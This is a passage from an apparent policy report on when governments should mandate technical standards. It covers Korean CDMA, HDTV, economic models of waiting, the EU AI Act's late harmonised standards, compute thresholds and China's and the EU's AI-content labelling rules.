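The mobile networks also had a planned successor. The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, began to set aside spectrum for 3G in 1992, before South Korea had settled on CDMA. Old CDMA phones worked on CDMA2000 networks and new phones worked on the old networks, so a carrier could upgrade one area at a time. Korean banks had no planned successor to ActiveX. But having a successor does not solve every problem, as Japan's phone makers found after PDC.

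Five cases are too few to show which of these features matters most. CDMA and GSM both had wide foreign use, several companies involved in revisions and a planned successor, so either might have succeeded with only one or two of these. Four of the five cases come from the mobile phone industry and three from South Korea. All five are well known because of how they turned out, and the results might differ in less famous cases. Gandal and colleagues cite high-definition television, where Japan and Europe settled on a standard very early and did worse than the United States, which let rival designs compete before choosing one.

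The case for CDMA, like the case against PDC, rests mostly on exports. Lasting use abroad is the most useful thing to know about a standard, but a government cannot observe it when choosing one. South Korea helped create the foreign market for CDMA by showing that it worked, so CDMA's wide use was partly a result of the mandate's success as well as a cause of it.

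## When should a government choose a standard, and when should it wait?

A government has the most influence over a standard before people have committed to any of the candidates, but that is also when it knows least about them. In *Narrow Windows, Blind Giants, and Angry Orphans* (1986), the economic historian Paul David called governments in this position "blind giants". The narrow window is the short period when a modest subsidy or order can still decide which standard wins. The angry orphans are users who chose a losing standard and own equipment that nobody supports any more. By the time officials can see which standard is better, so many people already use one of them that officials have lost most of their power to change the outcome.

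*Compatibility, Standardization, and Network Effects* (Gandal, 2002) notes that companies usually know more about costs and likely technical progress than the officials who regulate them. It also notes that the prospect of a mandate encourages companies to lobby for their own technology.

David Collingridge described a broader form of the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Society can easily change a technology while it is new, but cannot yet foresee the harm it will do. Once the harm is obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to correct, since he did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem. Paul David suggested that governments could gain time if they "try to delay the market from committing" (quoted in *Standards battles and public policy*, Cabral and Kretschmer, 2007).

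### A ten-year example

Suppose a government is deciding whether to require standard A, and cares about the next ten years. If it requires A now, the country gains 10 a year, or 100 in total. If it waits two years, people use a mixture of systems worth 6 a year in the meantime. When the two years end, there is an even chance that a better standard, B, appears, worth 15 a year. The government then requires B if it exists and A otherwise.

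Waiting yields 12 in the first two years. The other eight years are worth 120 with B and 80 with A, or 100 on average, so the total is 112.

A government that requires A now is sure of 100. If B appears, it can switch and gain an extra 5 a year for eight years. That is 40, minus the switching cost. As long as the switching cost is below 40, the expected total is

100 + ½ × (40 − switching cost)

If switching costs 10, this comes to 115, and the government should require A now. If switching costs 30, it comes to 105, and the government should wait. The two choices are equally good when switching costs 16.

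By waiting, the country loses 4 a year, or 8 over the two years, whether or not B appears. In return, it avoids the switching cost, which it would have paid only if B appeared. The government must therefore compare the cost of delay with the switching cost multiplied by the chance of needing to switch. If switching costs more than 40, the country never switches, and when B appears it loses the 40 it could have gained.

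The table gives the switching cost below which the government should require A now:

| Chance that B appears | Delay costs 4 in total | Delay costs 8 | Delay costs 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 16 | 32 | Any cost |
| 50% | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| 80% | 5 | 10 | 20 |

A government should hesitate to require today's technology if it expects rapid progress, unless it can easily switch later. It should choose a standard early if it expects little progress or if its citizens lose a lot from incompatible systems.

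Waiting is useful only if it brings information soon enough. Suppose the government learns about B only at the end of the fourth year. Four years at 6 yield 24, and the remaining six years yield 75 on average, for a total of 99. In that case, requiring A now is better, however much it costs to switch.

The time it takes to drop a standard matters just as much. Suppose B appears after two years, but parliament takes three more years to drop A. Only five years remain to use B, so the country can gain at most 25 from switching, instead of 40. Requiring A now is then better only if switching costs less than 1. A government that plans to choose early and correct mistakes later needs to be able to correct them quickly. South Korea was slow to correct its banking rules.

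### The risks of waiting

The example assumes that nobody becomes committed to A during the two years of waiting. But users may settle on A by themselves, as they do in Arthur's model, in which case the government still faces the switching cost. Puffert notes that David was interested in lock-in partly because it can happen before anyone knows what the alternatives are worth.

The market may also fail to produce any standard. In the early 1970s, Columbia and a rival group of JVC and RCA introduced incompatible systems for quadraphonic sound, which played music through four speakers. The companies dominated record production and offered plenty of popular music. But according to Gandal, customers feared choosing the losing system, so both sold slowly, and both had failed by the middle of the decade. An early mandate might have saved quadraphonic sound, but it might also have forced the industry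 to support a product that few people wanted.

*Intervention versus Inter-Platform Competition* (Friesenbichler, 2013) treats choosing a standard early as reasonable under four conditions. No alternative technology exists yet, so nobody has money tied up in a rival. The companies that agree on the standard are together large enough to make it widely used. The standard does not favour large companies over small ones. Finally, consumers can leave it without high switching costs.

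The last condition is the hardest to judge in advance, because switching costs depend on what people later build around the standard. The first condition also has a drawback, because when no alternative exists, officials have nothing to compare the standard with. Friesenbichler accepts that an early choice can shut out a young technology that would have been better, and sees only a limited role for governments that try to lead the market. Attempts to set another standard and repeat the growth that followed GSM failed.

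### Backing the leader or the laggard

A government can help one standard without mandating it, through subsidies or its own purchases. Cabral and Kretschmer examine which standard a government should help, and when.

Cabral and Kretschmer start from Arthur's model, in which a large enough lead settles the contest between two standards. Each user values one standard at 1 and the other at 0, and gains a further fixed amount for every person who already uses the standard they choose. They add the assumption that more than half of users prefer one of the standards, which makes it the better one. The government does not know which standard is better and can only count how many people have adopted each. It may intervene once, by directing the next few users to a standard of its choice.

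The right choice depends on whose welfare the government cares about. An extremely impatient government cares only about present users. If the leading standard has 30 users, the other has 20, and each user gains 0.1 when someone joins their standard, then a new user adds a total of 3 to existing users' welfare by joining the leader, but only 2 by joining the other. If the lead is large enough, this government should help the leader immediately.

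An extremely patient government cares only about future users, so it wants the better standard to win in the end. Cabral and Kretschmer prove that it should wait until the leading standard is about to win, then help the one that is behind by directing enough users to it to halve the lead.

Although the leader is probably ahead because more people like it, helping the laggard does little harm if the leader is better, because the leader will usually win anyway. Suppose that a lead of four settles the contest and that 60 per cent of users prefer the better standard. Cabral and Kretschmer's formulas imply that, without intervention, the better standard wins 835 contests out of 1,000.

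Suppose the government steps in whenever either standard reaches a lead of four, and directs the next two users to the other one. The better standard is ahead at that point in 835 contests, and the intervention makes it lose about 42 of them. The worse standard is ahead in the other 165, and the intervention lets the better one recover and win about 95. In total, the better standard wins about 888 contests. If the government acts earlier, at a lead of two, and directs only one user, the better standard wins about 851. The later intervention does more good because the government has seen more people choose.

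How patient a government should be depends partly on how long the technology will last. Cabral and Kretschmer contrast colour television in the 1950s with digital audio tape. Colour television had no likely replacement and would serve many future viewers, while digital audio tape faced competition from other ways of storing sound and seemed likely to be short-lived. They suggest that it may be best for a moderately patient government to favour neither standard.

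The advice to a patient government generously assumes that redirecting users costs nothing and that it does not matter how many early users end up with the losing standard. Redirecting two users is easy, but if the leading standard were ahead by 10 million users, the government would have to redirect 5 million to close the gap. The advice also assumes that the government can recognise the last moment before lock-in and will still have the power to act. A government that knows too little about the competing standards could easily miss that moment.

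The model also assumes that both standards are available from the start, are equally likely to be the better one, and never improve. Its result does not apply when the main uncertainty is whether something better will be invented, as in the ten-year example. Greenstein makes a related criticism of lock-in models in general, which he says treat a choice of standard as more final than it usually is, although companies constantly revise standards and some parts are easier to change than others. If users can still leave after a standard has won, a government has less reason to intervene at the last moment.

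Governments sometimes decide these contests without meaning to. By the late 1950s there were about a dozen designs for nuclear power reactors, and none was clearly superior. The US Navy chose light water reactors for its submarines, and by the time a civilian market emerged, that design was too far ahead for the others to catch up. Cabral and Kretschmer cite the economist Robin Cowan's finding that experts considered light water inferior to other designs. The Navy wanted a reactor that suited submarines, so its choice was little evidence of which design would be best for power stations.

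A temporary intervention can also have good permanent effects. The US Department of Agriculture supported integrated pest management, one of several competing ways to control pests, for a limited time. Farmers gain little by using a different method from their neighbours, so integrated pest management remained in use after the support ended. Cowan and Philip Gunby judged it the best option available. In both cases, whether lock-in did harm depended on what the government had picked.

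### How a shared standard affects research

In the models discussed so far, a government's choice does not affect how fast technology improves. *Evolving Technologies and Standards Regulation* (Cabral and Salant, 2009) argues that requiring a single standard can slow research, because companies that share a standard also share improvements to it and so have less incentive to invest in them.

The model has two companies, both using an old technology that either may improve once. In each period, they first decide whether to adopt a common standard, which is permanent. Each then chooses how much to spend on research. A probability of success *p* costs *p*²/2, so each equal increase in *p* costs more than the last. Under a common standard, both companies get the improvement if either succeeds. With separate standards, a company that succeeds alone can use its lead to bargain for more than half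 of the gain when the two later agree on a standard.

Suppose an improvement is worth 0.5 to each company when they share it equally, and a company that succeeds alone can bargain for an extra 0.1 at its rival's expense. Under a common standard, a company gains from its own success only if its rival fails, because otherwise it would have had the improvement anyway. If the rival's chance of success is *q*, the company sets its own chance to

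*p* = (1 − *q*) × 0.5

The companies are identical, so *p* equals *q*, and both are one third. The chance that at least one succeeds is 56 per cent.

With separate standards, a company that succeeds alone gains 0.6. If its rival succeeds too, its own success still saves it from losing 0.1 in the bargaining. It now sets

*p* = (1 − *q*) × 0.6 + *q* × 0.1

Both chances come to 40 per cent, and the chance that at least one company succeeds rises to 64 per cent.

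Cabral and Salant show that companies may prefer separate standards at first for this reason, even though a common standard would raise their profits in every period. In the example, each company expects to gain 0.222 after research costs under a common standard and 0.240 with separate ones, so it prefers separate standards if one period of incompatibility costs it less than 0.018. Once one company succeeds, there is no more research to encourage, and they adopt a common standard.

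The margin is small, and the result does not hold if incompatibility is expensive or the winner's advantage is too great. If a company that succeeded alone could keep the whole gain, each company would raise its chance of success to two thirds. The extra research would then cost so much that neither would be better off than under a common standard, even if incompatibility cost nothing.

Cabral and Salant assume that companies sharing a standard get each other's improvements in full, which they acknowledge is extreme. Patents often let an inventor charge for improvements to a shared standard, as Qualcomm did when South Korea required CDMA, and these payments restore some of the incentive to do research. Stronger incentives also do not guarantee a better result for customers. Gandal reviews other models and finds that incompatibility tends to bring new products to market sooner, while compatibility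 tends to bring them out at the best time.

A mandate's effect on customers depends on how much incompatibility harms them. Mobile callers could reach people on other networks whatever standard they used, so Cabral and Salant assume that separate standards mainly raised companies' costs. If separate standards harm customers greatly and companies' profits do not reflect that harm, a mandate may still make customers better off. The argument against a mandate is strongest while important research is unfinished, and does not apply once the research is done.

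### High-definition television

Japan chose a standard for high-definition television (HDTV) early and the United States waited, so comparing them allows a closer test of these ideas. Japan's public broadcaster, NHK, began research on HDTV in the 1960s. It developed a picture with 1,125 lines, compared with 525 in ordinary Japanese and American television, and used a largely analogue method called MUSE to fit it into a satellite channel. NHK started broadcasting for an hour a day in 1989 and expanded to eight hours a day in 1991. The first sets cost several million yen, or tens of thousands of dollars, so few households could watch. Nobody had to buy a set, and Cabral and Kretschmer describe the government's support as a direct subsidy, although Gandal calls Japan's early choice a mandate.

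The United States waited for digital television without having planned to. In 1986 its delegates supported NHK's format as a world standard for television studios, but European governments blocked the proposal. The next year American broadcasters asked the FCC to study HDTV, partly because they feared the FCC would otherwise give unused television channels to two-way radio services. The FCC set up a committee, which invited rival designs and arranged to test them.

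Most of the early proposals were analogue. In June 1990 the American company General Instrument entered a fully digital design, and within a year most of its main rivals had switched to digital. The committee ruled out analogue systems in 1993, and the remaining competitors combined their designs. The FCC adopted a standard based on the combined design in December 1996, and regular broadcasts began in November 1998. Digital signals could carry either a high-definition picture or several standard-definition programmes in an ordinary television channel.

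Because the US waited, Americans got HDTV about nine years after NHK's first daily broadcasts. They probably lost little, since few of them could have afforded a set in 1989. In the ten-year example, the case for waiting is strongest when delay does little harm and the better standard appears, as happened here.

Japan's early choice was costly, but it did not lock viewers in for long. NHK and the manufacturers had spent years on a transmission system with little future, but few households had bought sets for it. Japan began digital HDTV broadcasts by satellite in December 2000, only about two years after the United States, and closed the analogue service in 2007. Some of the earlier work remained useful, because the 1,080-line digital format descends from NHK's 1,125-line system.

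The HDTV case supports waiting more than it supports leaving the choice to the market. American viewers could not choose between rival systems in shops. *Antitrust, Intellectual Property and Standard-Setting Organizations* notes that the US government selected a standard in the 1990s, which differed from those adopted in Japan and Europe. Cabral and Kretschmer describe the FCC's approach to HDTV and mobile phones as letting market forces decide, which does not fit HDTV well. The FCC chose late, and laboratory tests gave it information that the government in Cabral and Kretschmer's model could get only by watching what people bought.

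Events fit Cabral and Salant's model better, because the companies worked on separate designs and combined them after the main technical advance. But each company was competing to have the government require its design. The prospect of a mandate therefore encouraged research, whereas an early mandate would have ended the contest before General Instrument entered it.

The United States also had to decide what to do about its existing colour sets, which could not show HDTV. Greenstein reports that many observers thought these sets too valuable to abandon and wanted an HDTV signal that the sets could receive, even if this meant somewhat lower picture quality. In 1990 the FCC chose to have stations broadcast the old and new signals on separate channels for a time. This used more of the radio spectrum, but it freed engineers from the limits of the old system.

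Luck played a large part in the American success. When the FCC began its study, many engineers thought it would be years before anyone could fit digital HDTV into an ordinary channel. If the committee had finished in 1989, it would probably have chosen an analogue system, much as Japan had. If digital compression had taken another ten years, Americans might have waited through the 1990s and then adopted an analogue system anyway. The FCC improved its chances by keeping the contest open and testing what companies offered, but it could not know that a digital design would arrive in time.

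## What happens when an AI law relies on standards that are not ready?

When the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, it set companies' legal duties and the dates they would begin, but left the technical detail to standards that nobody had yet written. By the summer of 2026, with the main duties about to start, only one of those standards was ready, and the EU postponed the duties.

The postponed duties apply to high-risk AI systems. These include stand-alone systems for sensitive uses such as recruitment, education and law enforcement, and systems built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The Act regulates general-purpose models separately, partly through a threshold for the computation used in training.

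### From a broad requirement to a standard

Since 1985, EU product legislation has set broad "essential requirements" and left the detail to standards. The AI Act, for example, requires a high-risk system to be appropriately accurate but gives no figure.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, described the next steps in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission requests standards from CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations made up of national standards bodies. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes the drafts. Each draft goes to a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment and the national bodies vote, and normally to a second, formal vote. After the standard is published, the Commission checks it against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

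Citation turns the document into a harmonised standard. From then on, the law presumes that a company following it meets the requirements it covers.

### How voluntary are the standards?

A company may ignore a harmonised standard, but it then has to show in its own way that it complies with the law. If it follows the standard, it is presumed to comply, and the burden of proving otherwise moves to public authorities, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

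The pressure is stronger for some products. Certain product laws let manufacturers assess their own goods if they have applied harmonised standards. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lets a manufacturer of a high-risk AI product use that option only if it has also applied standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, covering all of the Act's requirements for such systems. Otherwise it needs an outside assessor, called a notified body. Adam Leon Smith, one of the experts leading the standards work, points out that nearly all manufacturers of radio equipment had to plan for expensive outside assessment until cybersecurity standards for it gained legal recognition in 2025.

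The maker of a recruitment tool has more freedom, because biometric systems are currently the only stand-alone systems that may need a notified body. But if it ignored the standard, it would have to prove for itself that its tool complies with the law, and few companies are likely to want that.

The AI Act favors its standards less strongly than South Korea favored its accredited certificate, because the Act lets companies use other methods if they are willing to defend them.

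### The timetable

The Commission first asked for AI standards on 22 May 2023, before the Act became law, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. It revised the request in 2025 to match the final text. JTC 21 missed its August 2025 deadline to finish the standards.

In February 2025, about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the draft standards and found problems with their level of technical detail, their structure and scope, and how they fitted together. *AI Act standard setters' work needs many fixes* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission also criticised the drafts' alignment with the Act and the burden on small businesses.

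CEN and CENELEC responded that October by letting themselves skip the formal vote on drafts that passed public enquiry. They could publish such a draft and leave any comments for the next version. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) called this "an exceptional and temporary measure".

The first draft that reached an enquiry did not benefit from the shortcut. This draft, on quality management, sets out the procedures a company needs to develop and monitor its systems responsibly. It fell short on both of the required counts of national votes and drew 1,288 comments, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which takes part in JTC 21. The committee scheduled a five-day meeting in London in March 2026 to settle the disputed points. The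 revised text then went through a formal vote that closed on 11 June, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, the Commission cited it on 14 October. That was almost three years and five months after the first request.

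In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "Digital Omnibus", a package of amendments to the EU's digital rules. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that, under the proposal, the high-risk duties would have started when standards and other support became available. The adopted text, Regulation 2026/1744, sets fixed dates instead. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for stand-alone systems were due to begin.

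| | Original plan | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Standards ready | August 2025 | One cited, in October 2026 |
| Duties begin for stand-alone systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties begin for AI in products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

EN 18286 covers only the duty to have a quality management system, so a company that follows it still has no cited standard for accuracy, bias, risk management or cybersecurity. The drafts on risk management, cybersecurity and logging (the automatic recording of what a system does) went out for comment in May 2026. CEN-CENELEC expects to publish the cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282*, on 12 January 2027 and the logging standard, *prEN 18229-1*, on 30 May 2027.

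These dates leave little room for another failed vote. EN 18286 went from adoption to citation in about three months. At that pace, the Commission would cite the logging standard around the start of September 2027, leaving companies three months to apply it before the duties begin. The drafts on bias and data quality were further behind in early 2026.

### What would a testable clause say?

Under the Commission's checklist, harmonised standards should have wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices and tests that others can reproduce. Accuracy seems to be the easiest requirement to specify and test this way.

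A limit on the overall error rate would be a poor test for a tool that sorts job applicants into suitable and unsuitable. If only 10 in every 100 applicants are suitable, a tool that rejects everybody is right 90 per cent of the time. A better clause might allow the tool to reject no more than 10 per cent of suitable applicants, and require the tester to show this with 95 per cent confidence.

The clause also needs a minimum sample size. If the tool rejects 6 out of 100 suitable applicants, its true error rate could plausibly be from about 2 to 13 per cent, which is too wide a range to show whether the tool passes. If it rejects 60 out of 1,000, the range narrows to roughly 5 to 8 per cent, and the tool passes.

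The statistics are therefore manageable, but deciding who was suitable is much harder. Nobody knows how rejected applicants would have done in the job, so the tester has to rely on the judgement of earlier recruiters. Even if another laboratory could reproduce the result exactly, the test would still measure agreement with those recruiters, including any prejudices they had.

The 10 per cent limit is also arbitrary. It might be tolerable in a first screening of applications, but not in a system that looks for tumours. JTC 21's main standards apply across all sectors, so a standard on accuracy can hardly set one limit for every system. It can require each company to choose a measure, justify a limit and record the results. An inspector can check that a company has done this, but two companies could still set very different limits for similar tools, and the checklist is meant to prevent that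 kind of discretion.

Fundamental rights add a difficulty that better data would not remove. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) points out that earlier laws of this type protected health and safety, and that the AI Act extends the method to rights. Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants, with 40 suitable applicants in one group and 20 in the other. A tool that makes no mistakes would select those 60 people. If a clause required equal selection rates, the tool could still select 60 people only by taking 30 from each group, which would mean rejecting 10 suitable applicants and accepting 10 unsuitable ones. If the clause required equal error rates, the original result would pass. JTC 21's draft on bias covers ways to measure it, but choosing between these measures means deciding what counts as fair treatment.

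Risk to rights is even harder to quantify. The Act treats risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Engineers can estimate how often a machine guard will fail and what injuries will follow, but they have no agreed scale for the severity of a wrongly refused job or welfare payment. JTC 21 had trouble defining risk, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). The committee's later draft on risk management covers safety and fundamental rights together, and its test is whether a company's precautions reduce the risk to an "acceptable level".

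An existing international standard could not fill the gap. The Commission considered ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI within an organisation, but rejected it for the Act's quality management duty because its purpose and its idea of risk were too different from the Act's. ISO management standards mostly treat risk as uncertainty about whether an organisation will meet its own objectives, whereas the Act addresses harm to other people.

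Smith accepts that the Commission has asked for standards "where there is no existing state of the art". In those cases, JTC 21 has to do some of the research that a standard normally summarises.

### The danger of rushing and the danger of waiting

If the quality management draft had passed its enquiry, the October shortcut would have let CEN and CENELEC publish it without answering any of the comments. Companies would then have built their procedures around a text that its drafters expected to revise. The Commission could have refused to cite the standard, but it was under pressure to give companies something to follow before August 2026.

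The next version may also take a long time. Smith notes that the revision of the European cement standard has gone on for more than a decade. Under Regulation 2026/1744, the Commission is also to request further standards that combine the AI Act with laws on particular products, and these should be based on the AI Act standards already cited. The faults of a weak first standard could therefore spread to many others. The danger is smaller for EN 18286 than for standards that determine how companies build and test systems, because a company can rewrite its procedures more easily than a Korean bank could rewrite its website.

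The drawbacks of waiting will last beyond December 2027, because the Act exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin. The 2026 regulation clarifies that this exemption covers later copies of the same model. A company that launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements unless it significantly changes the design. Under the original date, the tool would have had to comply from launch.

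The exemption also gives companies a reason to keep old designs, since a major improvement would trigger the full set of duties. British railways kept their small coal wagons partly because the rules offered little reward for replacing them. Software usually changes faster than wagons, so many companies may give up the exemption within a few years. The companies least interested in improving their systems can keep it longest.

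The postponement removed an immediate problem for companies but did not settle what compliance will require. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says that Brussels had only gained time. Raposo's main complaint is that the Act requires too much of high-risk systems, and later dates do not change those requirements. The extra time is still useful if JTC 21 finishes its work, just as waiting helped in American high-definition television because a better design arrived before the decision.

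Under the Commission's original proposal, the duties would have started once the standards were ready, or by a final cut-off date at the latest. That would have given anyone who wanted to delay the duties a reason to slow the drafting. Fixed dates remove that reason, but the duties will now begin in December 2027 even if the standards are late again, unless the EU changes the law a second time.

### Who should write the standards?

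Karen Yeung, a law professor, and Patricia Shaw, who runs a consultancy, have both taken part in the standards work and think the wrong body is doing it. Under their proposal, set out in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, CEN and CENELEC would keep writing standards that make products work together or provide minimum protection for health and safety. The Commission would preside over the drafting of "common specifications", in a more open process, where a company's interests conflict with those of the people its product affects or the subject is politically contested.

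Critics argue that well-resourced companies can shape the current standards to suit themselves, with too little public scrutiny. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) recommended common specifications and a benchmarking institute to take up questions that JTC 21 avoided or answered badly.

Smith defends the slower method. In *We can't 'timebox' EU's AI standard setting, expert warns* (Bertuzzi, 2025), he calls it an "oversimplification" to say that large technology companies are deliberately delaying the work. He attributes the delay to the work's complexity, such as the need to reconcile fundamental rights with international standards, and says that building a solid consensus matters more than meeting a deadline. JTC 21 is also one of the largest and most varied committees in European standardisation, so agreement takes time.

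It is hard to establish who dominates the committee. Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group whose complaint led to the Ombudsman's inquiry, says that a few large companies do. The Commission replies that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts make up more than half of the members. Its figure comes from a survey that 146 of 195 eligible participants answered, and ETUC warns that the answers may not be representative. The Commission also has no record of whom the experts work for. Even a reliable headcount would not measure influence, because long projects are harder for small organisations to afford. However, a group representing small businesses leads the working group for risk and quality management standards.

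On 25 November 2026 the European Ombudsman found no maladministration by the European Commission. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies to work more openly.

Yeung and Shaw have the better argument about limits and trade-offs. Deciding how many suitable applicants a tool may reject, and how evenly those errors must fall, is a political choice, and a public body can be held to account for it. Their proposal would help less with measurement, because Commission officials would face the same missing data and unsettled methods as JTC 21 and would need many of the same experts. The Commission could set the limits while the committee writes the tests, or standards could be restricted to matters that are already settled.

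The Act lets the Commission write common specifications if standards are late or fail to protect fundamental rights. If technical complexity caused the delay, the Commission must take that into account before using this power (text reproduced by Springlex, 2024). In February 2026 the Commission said it had no current plan to use the power and might issue guidance instead. It would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. It may not know whether the logging standard is adequate until the summer of 2027, a few months before the duties begin.

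## Which technical choices in AI safety law could become outdated?

Rules already in force in Europe, the United States, China and South Korea set some technical details of AI regulation directly, rather than leaving them to standards that are still unfinished. Each contains a number, a file format or a call for tests, in areas where the technology changes within months. An outdated detail does little lasting harm if a government can replace it quickly, but the problem is more serious if companies have built their products around it, as Korean banks did with their plug-ins.

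### Compute thresholds

Several laws impose extra safety duties only on AI models whose training took more than a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. For a language model, the total is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives

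6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is above the European threshold but below the Californian and South Korean ones. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), South Korea set its threshold in the decree that implements its AI Basic Act.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Duties began | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2026 |
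| Main duties | Evaluate the model, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents | Publish safety information, report serious incidents | Manage risks throughout the system's life, protect users |
| Who can change the number | The Commission | The state legislature, with yearly advice from a state department from 2027 | The government, by decree |

A company can calculate how much computation training will use before it begins, at almost no cost, whereas a test for dangerous abilities needs a finished model. Models trained with more computation also tend to be more capable, as the research group Epoch AI notes in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). *Beyond Training* (2026) criticizes relying on thresholds alone but still calls them a useful first filter. In the EU, a model that crosses the threshold is only presumed to be risky. The company can argue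 that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as risky.

### Too high or too low?

Better training methods steadily reduce the computation needed for a given ability. If the amount falls threefold a year, an ability that took 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP three years later, far below the European threshold. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates of the yearly fall ranging from threefold to sixtyfold. At the highest rate, the same ability would take less than 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP after three years.

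The range makes it hard to say how often a legislature should revise its threshold. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP. A rival could match it with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, and so escape the European rule, after a little over two years at the slowest estimated rate or about seven months at the fastest. *The Closing Window* argues that governments would have to lower their thresholds to keep covering dangerous models. If a single consumer graphics chip were ever enough to train one, thresholds would stop working.

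Rising investment is a reason to raise compute thresholds instead of lowering them. Epoch AI's main projection is that the computation used in the largest training runs will grow 4.6-fold a year, or almost a hundredfold in three years. A threshold that started at 10²⁵ FLOP would then have to rise to about 10²⁷ to keep covering only the models nearest the frontier.

Whether a government should raise or lower the threshold over time therefore depends on what the threshold is for. It needs to lower the threshold if it fears one particular ability, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon, and raise it if it wants to supervise only the leading developers, so the same threshold cannot serve both purposes for long.

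A list by Epoch AI that runs to about mid-2025 contains 33 models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that might be. Only two have estimates above 10²⁶: xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The numbers are certainly higher now, but forecasts are the best guide to them. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. A regulator that could once examine every model above the threshold may have to choose which ones to examine.

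Only the company that trained a model can easily measure the computation used, and many companies do not publish the figure, so outsiders cannot easily check which models qualify. Epoch AI rates only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision. When it inferred computation from test scores, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, this method put one version of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 above the European threshold, at 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the true figure was below it, at 7.9 × 10²⁴.

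Thresholds also miss computation that a model uses after training. Many models now give better answers if they work longer on each question or try it several times. *Beyond Training* found no regime that imposes duties based on this computation. In its example, an ability that would normally take 10²⁶ FLOP of training might take only 10²⁴ if the model makes repeated attempts. A company can also stay below a threshold through distillation, which means training a small model on a large one's answers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

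Hooker's criticism is strongest against a law that treats the threshold as a measure of danger. If the threshold is only a first filter, some mistakes are acceptable as long as officials have another way to catch the models it misses. The EU has the power to designate smaller models, but it has been slow to develop it. MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025) reports that the Commission's research arm published several studies on the subject, including one on compute thresholds. Four months later, the Commission moved the criteria for designating models down its list of priorities, according to *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

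Even a badly outdated compute threshold is unlikely to lock anyone in. Raising or lowering it would change which companies have legal duties, but none would have to rebuild a model. The United States included a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in the AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule issued in January 2025, and dropped the whole rule that May. The greater risk is that officials with the power to update a threshold will neglect to do so.

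### Labels on AI-made content

Companies can mark AI-made content with a visible label, metadata or a watermark. Metadata is information stored in the file alongside the content, such as the time and place a photograph was taken. A watermark is part of the content itself. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it can be a subtle pattern in an image's pixels or a slight bias in the words a model chooses. A screenshot copies the picture but not the metadata, so a watermark is more likely to survive, though a determined person can remove either.

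China has written the most exact requirements. Inside Privacy (2025) reports that the government released its labelling measures and a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, in March 2025, and that both took effect that September. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, the text of a visible label on an image must be at least 5 per cent as high as the image's shortest side, or 54 pixels on a 1,080 by 1,920 pixel image. A video label must appear in the opening frame and last at least two seconds. An audio file can carry a spoken notice or a short-long-short-short rhythm, which is Morse code for "AI".

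The standard also requires a metadata field with "AIGC" in its name and set places for the names of the company that generated the content and the platform that distributed it. Watermarks are optional.

The EU's AI Act instead requires a result. Companies that provide generative AI must give its output machine-readable marks that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as is technically feasible. Businesses that publish deepfakes, meaning realistic but false images, audio or video, must also disclose that AI made them. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date, with a transition until 2 December for systems already on the market.

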